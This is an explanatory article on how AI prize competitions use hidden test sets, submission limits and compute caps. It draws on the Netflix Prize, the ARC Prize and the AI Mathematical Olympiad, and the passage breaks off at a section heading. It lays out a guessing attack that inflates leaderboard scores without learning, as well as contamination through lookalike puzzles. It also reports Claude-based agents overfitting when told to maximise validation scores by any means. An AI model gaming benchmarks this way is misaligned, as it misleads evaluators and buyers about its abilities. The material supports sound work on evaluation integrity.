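# Compute caps and hidden test sets in open AI prize competitions

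## How does an open AI prize competition score its entries?

An open AI prize competition is a public contest that pays for software that can solve problems its developers have never seen. The organiser writes the problems, keeps them secret, runs each entrant's program on them with limited hardware and time, and ranks the programs by how many problems they solve. The two best-known contests are the ARC Prize, which uses visual puzzles, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which uses competition mathematics. Both run on Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts machine-learning contests.

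A program can do well on familiar problems by memorising the answers. A hidden test set prevents this, at least at first, because the organiser withholds the problems and their answers from the people it is scoring. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, also restrict access to their questions. They have published much less about how well their tests keep working, whereas prize competitions have a long public record of rules, scores and failures.

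### The Netflix Prize and the split test

Much of the machinery dates from a contest about film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-rental company, offered one million dollars to whoever could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. It released about 100 million ratings for training, plus a list of 2.8 million customer-and-film pairs with the ratings removed. Entrants sent in a predicted rating for every pair, and Netflix computed the root mean squared error:

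RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ is the predicted rating for pair i, rᵢ is the rating the customer gave, and N is the number of pairs. A lower score is better.

Netflix divided the 2.8 million pairs into two halves. Errors on the "quiz" half appeared on a public leaderboard, while errors on the "test" half stayed secret and decided the winner. Entrants did not know which pairs belonged to which half, and a team could submit only once a day. Netflix set these rules because every leaderboard score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A team that tries many variants and keeps the one that scores best ends up with a program partly fitted to the quirks of the quiz half, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. Teams could not fit a program to the test half this way because they received no scores on it.

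The split affected who won. In July 2009, a team called The Ensemble finished first on the public leaderboard with an error of 0.8553, ahead of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos at 0.8554. On the secret half, both teams scored 0.8567. Ties went to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which had submitted about twenty minutes before The Ensemble, won the million dollars.

Kaggle made the same split standard. It divides each test set, usually at random, into a public part for the running leaderboard and a private part for the final ranking, as explained in *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a section of a Packt handbook for Kaggle entrants. The two scores rarely match exactly. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) gives one team's full record in a 2026 contest on reading knee scans. The team's first entry scored 0.735 on the public part and 0.713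 on the private part, and its final entry scored 0.958 and 0.943. The private scores, which the team saw only after the contest closed, were lower throughout. Most of the gap is probably due to which scans landed in which part, because it was already there at the first entry, before the team had any leaderboard scores of its own to learn from.

Netflix's design also let entrants study the test questions, because it withheld only the answers. In many contests, a patient person could answer such questions by hand. Kaggle addressed this with code competitions, in which entrants submit a program instead of a list of predictions. They receive a few sample problems to develop against, and Kaggle swaps in the real test set when it runs the program. The ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize both work this way.

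### What an ARC puzzle looks like

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first contest on the puzzles ran on Kaggle in 2020 with a $20,000 prize pool and 913 teams. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize in 2024 with over $1 million in prizes. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, replaced them in the 2025 contest.

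Each puzzle, or task, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A single unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example with two-by-two grids. In the first pair, the input has one coloured cell, at the top left, and that colour fills the whole output grid. In the second and third pairs, the input has one cell of a different colour at the bottom left, and again the colour fills the output grid. The test input has a cell of a fourth colour at the bottom right, so the correct output is a grid filled with that colour.

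Neither that colour nor that position occurs in the example inputs, so copying an earlier answer fails. Real tasks are far harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours, and each task follows its own rule.

An answer grid counts as correct only if its size and every cell are right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the rules page for the 2026 contest, requires exactly two answer grids for each test input and gives full credit if either is correct. The second attempt helps when the examples fit more than one rule, because a program can submit a grid for each of two rules. It barely helps blind guessing. Even a two-by-two grid in ten colours has 10,000 possible answers, so two guesses have a 1 in 5,000 chance of including the right one. Human testers also had two attempts, and ARC Prize (2025) kept only the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that at least two people had solved within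 that limit.

The organiser sorts the tasks into sets according to who may see them.

| ARC-AGI-2 task set | Tasks | Who sees it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Building and training programs |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Entrants' own trial runs |
| Semi-private | 120 | The organiser and Kaggle, plus outside companies' servers when the organiser tests their models | Standings during the contest; scores of commercial models |
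| Private | 120 | A small number of trusted parties | Deciding the prizes |

The semi-private set has no counterpart in the Netflix Prize. It exists because people also want to know how commercial models perform. Those models run only on their makers' computers, so the organiser has to send the tasks to the company to test one. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It never sends them the private set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) dates the semi-private set to mid-2024, when ARC-AGI-1 gained 100 such tasks alongside its existing 100 private ones.

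The semi-private standings are useful as a forecast only if the two hidden sets are about equally hard. ARC Prize calibrated both sets and the public evaluation set to within one percentage point of each other, based on results from people and AI systems.

### One entry, from upload to final score

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that starts from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Several copies of the model work separately on each task, writing and testing small programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids. A further step inspects the proposed solutions and revises the answers. Frieder had to compress the model heavily to fit it on the contest's machine, which has four modest graphics processors. The contest allows twelve hours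 for the run.

An entry like this reaches Kaggle as a notebook, a file of code that runs from top to bottom without human input. Kaggle runs it twice, according to ARC Prize's starter kit for ARC-AGI-3, a parallel contest built on small interactive games. In the first run, Kaggle only checks that the code executes without errors. The second run begins when the entrant presses the submit button, which uses up part of a daily allowance. Kaggle then runs the program on the hidden problems and posts a score on the leaderboard. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the program attempts both the semi-private and private hidden sets, which Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, say added up to 240 tasks for their own 2026 system. During the contest, the entrant learns only the score on the semi-private tasks, where Frieder's best was 87.22%.

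Entries run without an internet connection, so a program cannot send the hidden tasks to its author. This also rules out every commercial model that needs a network connection, including GPT and Claude. Entrants must therefore submit a complete system that someone else could later run. As a result, the contest does not measure the strongest models. ARC Prize ranks those on a separate leaderboard that uses the semi-private set, allows internet access and pays no prizes.

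Each score reveals a little about the hidden test set. The daily allowance, like Netflix's limit of one submission a day, slows this but does not stop it, because a contest lasts for months and many teams enter. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest, or about ten per team. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams across the 2026 contests on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

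Before the deadline, a team must also choose which of its submissions count. According to Packt, each Kaggle contest sets its own number of final choices. Without this rule, the organiser would have to take each team's best private score from all its submissions, and a team could improve its chances of a lucky score just by submitting more often. Teams choose without seeing their private scores, so they bear the risk of choosing badly and can either trust the leaderboard or hedge. Frieder seems to have hedged, since one of the selected submissions in each contest used weights from an additional round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

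Submissions for 2026 closed on 2 November. Teams in line for an ARC Prize must then publish their code, under a licence that lets anyone use it freely, before they learn their private score. ARC Prize says the purpose of the competition is to make the winning methods available to everyone. Publishing first also prevents a team from learning that it has won, deciding that its method is worth more commercially than the prize, and keeping the method private. Something similar happened in 2024, when MindsAI, a leading team, chose not to share its solution. ARC Prize introduced the publish-first rule the following year, probably in response.

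The organiser then releases the private scores for the first and only time. The top teams receive money whatever their scores, but part of the fund is paid only if a team reaches 85%, or about 102 of 120 tasks. This threshold gives entrants a target that does not depend on other teams' scores. If nobody reaches it, the money rolls over, as happened in 2024 and in 2025, when $700,000 was at stake. For 2026 the organiser cut the sum tied to the threshold on ARC-AGI-2 to $150,000 and promised it to the first eligible solution to reach 85%. It announced the results on 4 December. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85%, the best with 91.25%, and shared the $150,000.

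### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023. Half the money is for an openly shared model that performs at the level of a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. The rest pays for smaller progress prizes, which run as code competitions on Kaggle. Performance on 50 new problems that no entrant has seen decides each progress prize, while a separate set of problems determines the leaderboard during the contest. The problems have to be new because old olympiad problems and their full solutions are widely available online, and are therefore in the training data of any modern language model.

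Every answer is a whole number. At the real olympiad, students write proofs and human judges grade them, but doing this for thousands of entries would be slow and open to dispute. Whole numbers can be graded without a judge, and in the first two rounds, where answers ran from 0 to 999, a blind guess had a one in a thousand chance of being right. The format doesn't check the reasoning, so a program that reaches the right number through a faulty argument earns the same point as one that has a proof.

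The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a related contest on the inner workings of models, closely resembles the ARC Prize. It also runs entries offline on a hidden test and restricts submissions, for much the same reasons. Its stated aim is to limit cheating and overfitting, and it adds compliance checks after the deadline.

Most rules in these contests fall into three groups. Some determine whether the problems and answers are hidden and how many scores an entrant may see before the contest ends. Others, called compute caps, limit the hardware, time or money that a program may use, usually while it is answering the test. The rest govern the harness, the software that feeds the model the task, keeps its memory and gives it tools. Frieder could build any harness that would run offline on the contest's machine, whereas ARC Prize, when it tests a commercial model on the same kind of puzzle,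 gives the model the task with no tools and takes the grid it returns.

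## How much does a hidden test set lose each time it is used?

A score on a hidden test set can be too high even if no entrant has seen the problems. The cause may be luck, if the problems happen to suit the program, or adaptive overfitting, in which entrants gradually fit their programs to leaderboard scores. Luck affects even the first entry, while overfitting builds up with each score the organiser publishes, which is why people speak of a test set wearing out.

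### Luck on 120 tasks

Suppose a program would solve 24% of all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles the organiser could ever write. On a random draw of 120 puzzles it will rarely solve exactly 24%. The typical distance from the true rate is the standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of puzzles. For p = 0.24 and n = 120, the formula gives an error of 3.9 percentage points, so about 95% of draws would give a score between 16% and 32%. Halving the error takes four times as many puzzles. The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives an error of zero for a program that solves no puzzles, which matters for small tests of dangerous abilities.

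The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on the private set and the runner-up scored 16.53%, according to ARC Prize. If the two programs' errors were unrelated, the standard error of that gap would be about 5 points, so a different sample of puzzles could plausibly have made the gap much smaller. The fourth and fifth place entries scored 6.67% and 6.53%, a difference of about a sixth of a puzzle.

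Luck of this size can also distort an organiser's own checks. Under ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy*, staff accept an outside team's new ARC-AGI-2 score only if its public and semi-private scores are within 3 points of each other. If both sets were random draws of 120 puzzles, the two scores of a program with a true rate of 50% would differ by more than 3 points about two times in three by chance alone. The organiser matched the difficulty of the sets, which should help, but a 3-point limit still looks tight.

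A contest adds a further problem, because people look at the top of the table. Suppose 1,000 teams have programs with the same true rate of 24% and independent luck. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the leader would score nearly 37% on average.

| Independent, equally able entries | Expected excess of the best score on 120 tasks | On 10,000 items |
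|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 12.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 15.0 points | 1.6 points |

The excess grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of entries. The size of the test set affects it far more.

### Why similar entries drift less

Real entries are not independent, because teams start from the same few open-weight models and copy each other's published methods. Their entries tend to solve and fail the same puzzles, so a thousand near-copies of one program count as little more than one independent draw.

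*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 well-known models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Across all 2,145 pairs of models, both were right or both were wrong on the same picture 85% of the time on average, compared with 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes.

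At the average accuracy of those models, 75.6%, this agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes. If the mistakes of entries on 120 tasks were equally correlated, the luckiest of 1,000 entries would score about 8 points too high instead of 12.6. The luck that all entries share would still raise or lower all the scores together, which distorts them but hardly affects the ranking.

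Mania and colleagues also calculated how many more models a test set can evaluate when similarity between models is taken into account. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard calculation guarantees, with 95% probability, that about 257,000 models can all receive scores within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number. Both figures assume that nobody chooses a model in response to earlier scores.

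### How pure guessing climbs a leaderboard

A hidden test set can lose much more with each use once teams respond to their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack that involves no learning. The attack could be used, for example, on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions with a public leaderboard.

1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question.
2. Submit them all and note the scores, which cluster around 50%.
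3. Throw away every sheet that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining sheets give, and submit the result.

With 4,000 questions, a sheet of coin-toss answers that scored above 50% beats chance by only about 0.6 points on average, so a single sheet is nearly useless. But in a majority vote over about 500 such sheets, the random errors largely cancel out and the small edges add up. By this arithmetic, the final sheet scores about 61%. It would score 50% on new questions, because it contains only information about this test's answer key.

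Blum and Hardt's own simulation used 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The leaderboard score rose with the number of submissions, but the final answer sheet scored at chance on the other 8,000 questions.

In general, an entrant who uses earlier scores to choose later submissions can inflate the score on an ordinary leaderboard by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. Ten times as many submissions therefore allow about three times the inflation. If the entrant fixes all k submissions in advance, the inflation grows only as √(log k / n). In both cases, it is larger on smaller tests. On 120 yes-or-no questions, the same 1,000 coin-toss sheets would produce a score of about 94%.

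ARC puzzles are harder to attack this way, since a random grid is almost never right. A team with several working programs could still choose among the programs' answers at random, task by task, and use the scores to find out which mixture does best on the hidden set. Few teams would do this on purpose, but a team that tries forty settings and keeps the best is doing a mild version of this.

### The Ladder

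The attack depends on getting a precise score for every bad entry. Blum and Hardt therefore proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that gives a new score only for a clear improvement. The organiser picks a step size η, say 0.01, and keeps track of the entrant's best published score. The organiser then scores each new entry in private. If a score beats the best published one by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again and learns only that the new entry was not clearly better.

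This works because it limits how many different score histories an entrant could see. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the record can improve at most about 1/η times, and each improvement can take only about 1/η values. The entrant learns about the hidden answers only through these improvements, so limiting the possible histories also limits the possible final programs. The organiser can then apply the ordinary calculation for entries fixed in advance to all of those programs at once.

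With a well-chosen step, the published record stays within an error proportional to

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the best entry so far. On 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 1,000 submissions raises this bound by about 6%, whereas the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard roughly triples. No method can do better than √(log k / n), so the Ladder's guarantee is not the best conceivable.

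A fixed step is hard to choose before a contest begins, so Blum and Hardt also gave a version that sets the step from the data. It compares the new entry with the record holder item by item and requires a gain of at least one standard error of the difference. Suppose a new ARC entry solves six tasks that the record holder missed and misses two that it solved. The gain is 3.3 points and the required step is 2.3 points, so the organiser publishes the new score. If the entry instead solves five new tasks and misses three, the gain is only 1.7 points and the organiser keeps the old score.

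They replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version. The rankings barely changed. Within the top ten, only a few neighbouring entries swapped places, and the differences were not statistically significant. Under the guessing attack, the Ladder's scores stayed within the range that luck alone would produce.

However, the formal guarantee is of little use to a contest with 120 tasks. With n = 120 and ten submissions, the bound allows an error of about 60 points, even at the best step size. The proof covers the worst possible entrant, and the error in practice is probably much smaller.

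Limiting each entrant to one account also matters. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that, under the Ladder, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

Some leaderboards report several scores per entry. Language-model benchmarks, for example, often have one column per subject or skill. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the protection weakens as the number of columns grows. More columns give an entry more ways to be best, so many more entries count as improvements, and each improvement reveals something about the test set. In the worst case, the number of test items needed grows exponentially with the number of columns, until it reaches the number needed for a leaderboard that answers every query.

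They then attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks with a variant of the majority vote. Each submission was a random rule for sending each question to one of two existing models. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a record. In the other, the attacker saw the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. At the 90th percentile of trials, the gap between scores on reused and fresh questions, averaged over the benchmarks, was 4.1 points with overall scores and 8.4 points with task scores. The attacker undeservedly came first on the reused questions in 49% and 95% of trials, respectively. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, so they show what a determined cheat could do rather than what happens in ordinary development. They suggest that an organiser reveals less by publishing only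 a single total, as ARC Prize does during its contest, than by publishing a breakdown.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies ideas from privacy research to the problem. In its method, Thresholdout, the developer already has a score on the training data, so the hidden set is needed only to check whether that score is inflated.

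For each program, the organiser compares the average score on the training data with the average on the hidden set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, for instance 0.01 plus a little random noise, the organiser returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the program passed. If they differ by more, the organiser returns the hidden score with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering.

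The noise keeps each answer from depending much on any single hidden item. A developer who cannot detect the influence of individual items cannot fit a program to them. The number of checks can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them reveal an inflated score, because those are the checks that use up the set.

The method needs a large hidden test set. With the constants in the proof, 100 checks to within 10 points at 95% confidence would require about 1.4 million hidden items, even with a budget of one. The constants are surely pessimistic. The method would also be awkward to use for ARC, since many entrants train on the public puzzles until they solve nearly all of them, and almost every check would then count against the budget.

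### What happened in real contests

The theory gives a worst case. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined how much overfitting occurred in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had overfitted to the leaderboard, their public scores should be higher than their private ones, and the gap should be larger among the leaders.

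For most contests the two scores agreed closely. Among the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, average differences were mostly within 2 points and fell about equally in both directions, as chance would produce. In the four largest of these contests, one of which drew 35,247 submissions, the researchers also looked at the top tenth of entries. Two of the four showed a difference of about one point, and the public score was higher in only one of those two.

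The researchers still found faint signs of adaptation. When they compared each gap with what a random split would produce, surprisingly large gaps were more common among the top entries than among the rest, and least common among teams' first submissions. On test sets with hundreds of thousands of items, this comparison can detect even a tiny bias, so the effect can be real but too small to matter.

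Five contests had much larger differences. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. The other four had effectively very small test sets: a public part with 90 items, private parts with 100 and 209 items, and a set of brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. The ARC Prize, with 120 tasks, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, with 50 problems, have similarly small test sets, so the reassuring result may not hold for them.

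Recht and colleagues (2019) tested much older benchmarks by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could and rescored existing models. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the results as accuracy drops of 11 to 14% on ImageNet and 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10.

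Those drops probably occurred because the new pictures were somewhat harder, not because of overfitting. Overfitting should have hurt later models more, since their developers had more years of scores to learn from. But the models ranked in almost the same order on the new pictures as on the old ones.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by training 36,000 models on five image and language datasets, trying 30 settings at a time. They picked the best setting once on a separate validation set and once on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. When every model had this advantage, the same model came first on all five datasets and only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. When only one model had it, 18 of the 40 models gained at least one place. So a contest's ranking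 can stay mostly the same despite a good deal of tuning on its leaderboard, as long as everyone does about the same amount.

Random search is a weak form of adaptation because no choice depends on the previous score, whereas AI research agents adapt constantly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents based on Claude develop models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. Scores on the validation data stayed close to scores on untouched data throughout.

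Their explanation is that a good method usually has a short description. They compressed each agent's strategy into 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave it to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation scores. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A description that short can't record the quirks of thousands of validation items. They also replaced the numerical scores with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", and the agents did as well or slightly better on all eight datasets.

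The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. An entrant in a code competition cannot see the hidden tasks unless those tasks leak.

Blum and Hardt had offered the related explanation that developers who only ask whether an entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. These accounts could all be true, as could the explanation that models are similar. But they describe ordinary developers, and a million-dollar prize may attract people who behave differently.

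### Baidu's extra accounts

The best-known breach of a submission limit involved ImageNet's yearly recognition contest, whose server scored entries on 100,000 hidden pictures and allowed each team two submissions a week. In 2015 Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported that its system's five guesses missed the correct label on 4.58% of the pictures, compared with 4.82% for Google's. In June the organisers announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 within five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organisers asked Baidu not to enter the contest or use the server for a year, and the company dismissed the head of the team.

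It is hard to say how much the extra submissions helped. Baidu led Google by 0.24 points. If Baidu had submitted 200 equally good and unrelated systems, luck would have inflated the best score by about 0.18 points, three quarters of the lead. The real figure is smaller to the extent that Baidu's systems were similar, as they surely were, and larger to the extent that the team learned from each score. Nobody outside Baidu could tell how much of the lead came from real progress and how much from picking the best of many scores, which was reason enough to discard the result. Baidu's case also matches the unfair one in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, in which one competitor tunes on the test set and the others do not.

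### What each safeguard achieves

A submission limit reduces k, and because the possible inflation grows as √(k/n), cutting submissions to a quarter halves it. This is not enough to stop a determined cheat on a small test set. At Netflix's rate of one entry a day, a guesser would have had about 220 tries during the 2025 ARC contest, enough to score more than 75% on 120 yes-or-no questions. With ordinary teams, the limit probably does more good by keeping them on roughly equal terms, but only if the organiser can detect duplicate accounts.

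Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting that they doubt limits on reuse add much reliability. But Kaggle limited how often entrants could submit in these contests, so the data cannot show what would have happened without a limit.

Coarser scores reveal less about the hidden test set with each submission, but the rounding has to be drastic to make a difference. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, and Blum and Hardt proved that the guessing attack still works if scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is about 9 percentage points for 120 tasks. Rounding the top five private scores of 2025 to steps of that size would have produced a three-way tie for third place. Publishing only clear improvements, as the Ladder does, hurts entrants less, and the experiments with one-bit feedback suggest that entrants have little need for the detail it withholds.

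Scoring the private set once, after entries close, removes adaptive overfitting from the result. This is the strongest of these protections and the only one that works equally well with 120 tasks or 100,000. ARC Prize Foundation tries to do something similar with commercial models. It runs each test once, without averaging over runs, and tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool, but it often tests the same model at several reasoning levels.

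Scoring programs only once does not remove the effect of luck. A program with a true rate of 82% would still reach the 85% threshold on 120 tasks nearly one time in four. With two independent programs of that quality, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 41%, which is why there is a limit on final choices. The winner's score is also higher than its true rate on average, because a program is more likely to finish first if the selection of tasks happened to favour it. Only more tasks, or a second set of new ones, would correct that.

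## How else does a hidden test set stop being a fair test, and can it be renewed?

A contest that scores entries on its private set only once, after submissions close, avoids adaptive overfitting to the leaderboard. The result can still mislead if the puzzles were weak, if a program was trained on close copies of them, or if someone involved had seen the questions or answers. Researchers call a test contaminated when its problems, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data. Secrecy keeps the problems out of that data, but a model may still have trained on close variants.

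### Weak puzzles in a set that served four contests

The private set of ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019 and had only 100 tasks. Contests in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 gave entrants running scores on it. In *ARC Prize 2024*, their technical report on that year's contest, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues estimate that entrants received roughly 10,000 scores in total. If 10,000 unrelated programs each had a true success rate of 24%, the best score on 100 tasks would be about 16 points too high through luck alone. Real entries were similar to one another, so the actual inflation was smaller, but nobody could work out how much smaller without a fresh set of equal difficulty.

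The same report describes a second flaw, which was present from the start. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49 of the 100 tasks, and the successful programs all used some form of brute-force search. Such a program tries combinations of simple grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring, until one turns every example input into its output. This requires no understanding of the puzzle. With 100 operations there are a million possible sequences of three, which a computer can check quickly.

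The 2020 winner solved only about 20% of the tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The 49% figure came from pooling the results of all the teams, which used different libraries. Still, a later system could have scored nearly 50% by searching more, and that score would have looked like progress in reasoning. For ARC-AGI-2, the organiser removed tasks that the 2020 programs had solved.

Flawed tasks can also make it harder to compare the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ten releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026 with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the most likely explanation is that the last one or two tasks are ambiguous or contain a mistake. Whatever the cause, the set can no longer rank the leading models.

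### Practising on lookalikes

A developer has no need of a leaked puzzle if it can make a million similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* sets out a simple way to do this:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. Let it try to solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

After enough rounds, most hidden puzzles will closely resemble one in the training data. The model can then answer largely from experience, although the test is supposed to measure how well it solves unfamiliar puzzles. This works only if the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 they do by design, because the two sets have to be alike for the public score to predict the hidden one.

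ARC Prize believes this has happened, and its main evidence comes from a late 2025 test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. ARC Prize sends each puzzle to a model as lists of digits, with no mention of ARC or of colours. ARC's own website and data viewers draw the grids in colour, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code.

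The model must have seen ARC puzzles in training, since it would have no other reason to call a 6 magenta. But the organiser publishes more than a thousand training tasks, and programmers have discussed them online for years, so any model trained on a large part of the web might have learned which colour each digit stands for. The remark doesn't show that Google had seen hidden puzzles or mass-produced similar ones. ARC Prize concluded that this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but it could not measure how much or tell whether the training was deliberate. One possible check would be to replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols and see how far the score falls, since a model that has learned the general skill should lose little.

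The Decoder reports that Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, found that many of those models did significantly worse on semi-private ARC tasks than on public ones. The drop looks like a result of memorising the public tasks, but on ARC-AGI-1 those tasks are also easier, so a model that had seen neither set would still show part of it.

Whether practice of this kind is unfair depends on what the score is for. The winning team of the 2025 contest trained openly on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and every other team could do the same. But if a company has trained its model heavily on ARC puzzles, a buyer comparing commercial models can learn from a high score how well the model solves ARC puzzles, but little about how well it would handle new problems at work.

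ARC Prize Foundation tries to reduce this risk by choosing whom it tests. For its main leaderboard, a company selling access to a model must take in more than $10 million a month, because ARC Prize assumes that a firm with many paying customers has to make its models generally useful. This seems only half right, since large firms also advertise their benchmark scores, and ARC Prize itself mentions marketing as a motive for training to the test.

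### Sending the puzzles to the companies under test

ARC Prize Foundation requires a zero-data-retention agreement before it sends semi-private puzzles to a company, so the company keeps no copy of a request after answering it. Without such an agreement, companies often store requests for a while to investigate abuse. The foundation also turns off web search during tests, because a model's search might leave a puzzle in a search engine's records.

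An outsider has no direct way to confirm that a company has kept such an agreement. The organiser also depends on many of these agreements. ARC Prize's results page lists 38 releases from 14 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026. When a developer publishes a model's weights but sells no access to it, the organiser rents the model from another provider, so one more company handles the puzzles. The organiser withholds the answers, but this offers little protection because a strong model can solve most of the puzzles itself and check its solutions against the examples.

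The arrangement broke down on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company described it as more capable than any model it had made generally available. Under a new rule introduced with the release, Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, and it withdrew zero data retention from any workspace that could access this class of model. ARC Prize Foundation then declined to run its verified tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also held back their private test questions.

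Anthropic had a serious reason for the rule, which it explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Some attacks become visible only across many requests. Somebody trying to get past a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. Each version may look harmless, and a company that deletes every request immediately cannot compare them. Anthropic also limited who could look at the stored data. By default no employee can read it, but a small group may review flagged conversations, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

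With those safeguards, the chance that the 120 puzzles would end up in a future Claude's training data was probably small. The foundation still had good reasons to refuse. A leak is permanent and hard to detect, and if the foundation waived its main security rule for one company, it would struggle to enforce the rule with the next. Its published policy also allows no exceptions.

ARC Prize did eventually test Fable 5 on the puzzles, and now lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic probably granted the foundation an exemption, because it has since begun to notify some organisations that they may use Fable with zero data retention. The foundation may instead have accepted the risk for two older sets that were close to retirement. That would fit the lack of an ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, but this is weak evidence because many listed models lack one. Fable 5.2, which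 belongs to the same restricted class, has scores on all three versions, so by November the foundation was testing these models on the newest puzzles too.

In between, in July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which was outside the restricted class. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the absence of data retention among the model's features, and ARC Prize scored it on all three benchmarks. The dispute therefore affected only the most capable models, which are the ones people most want an outside score for.

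### When the company under test paid for the questions

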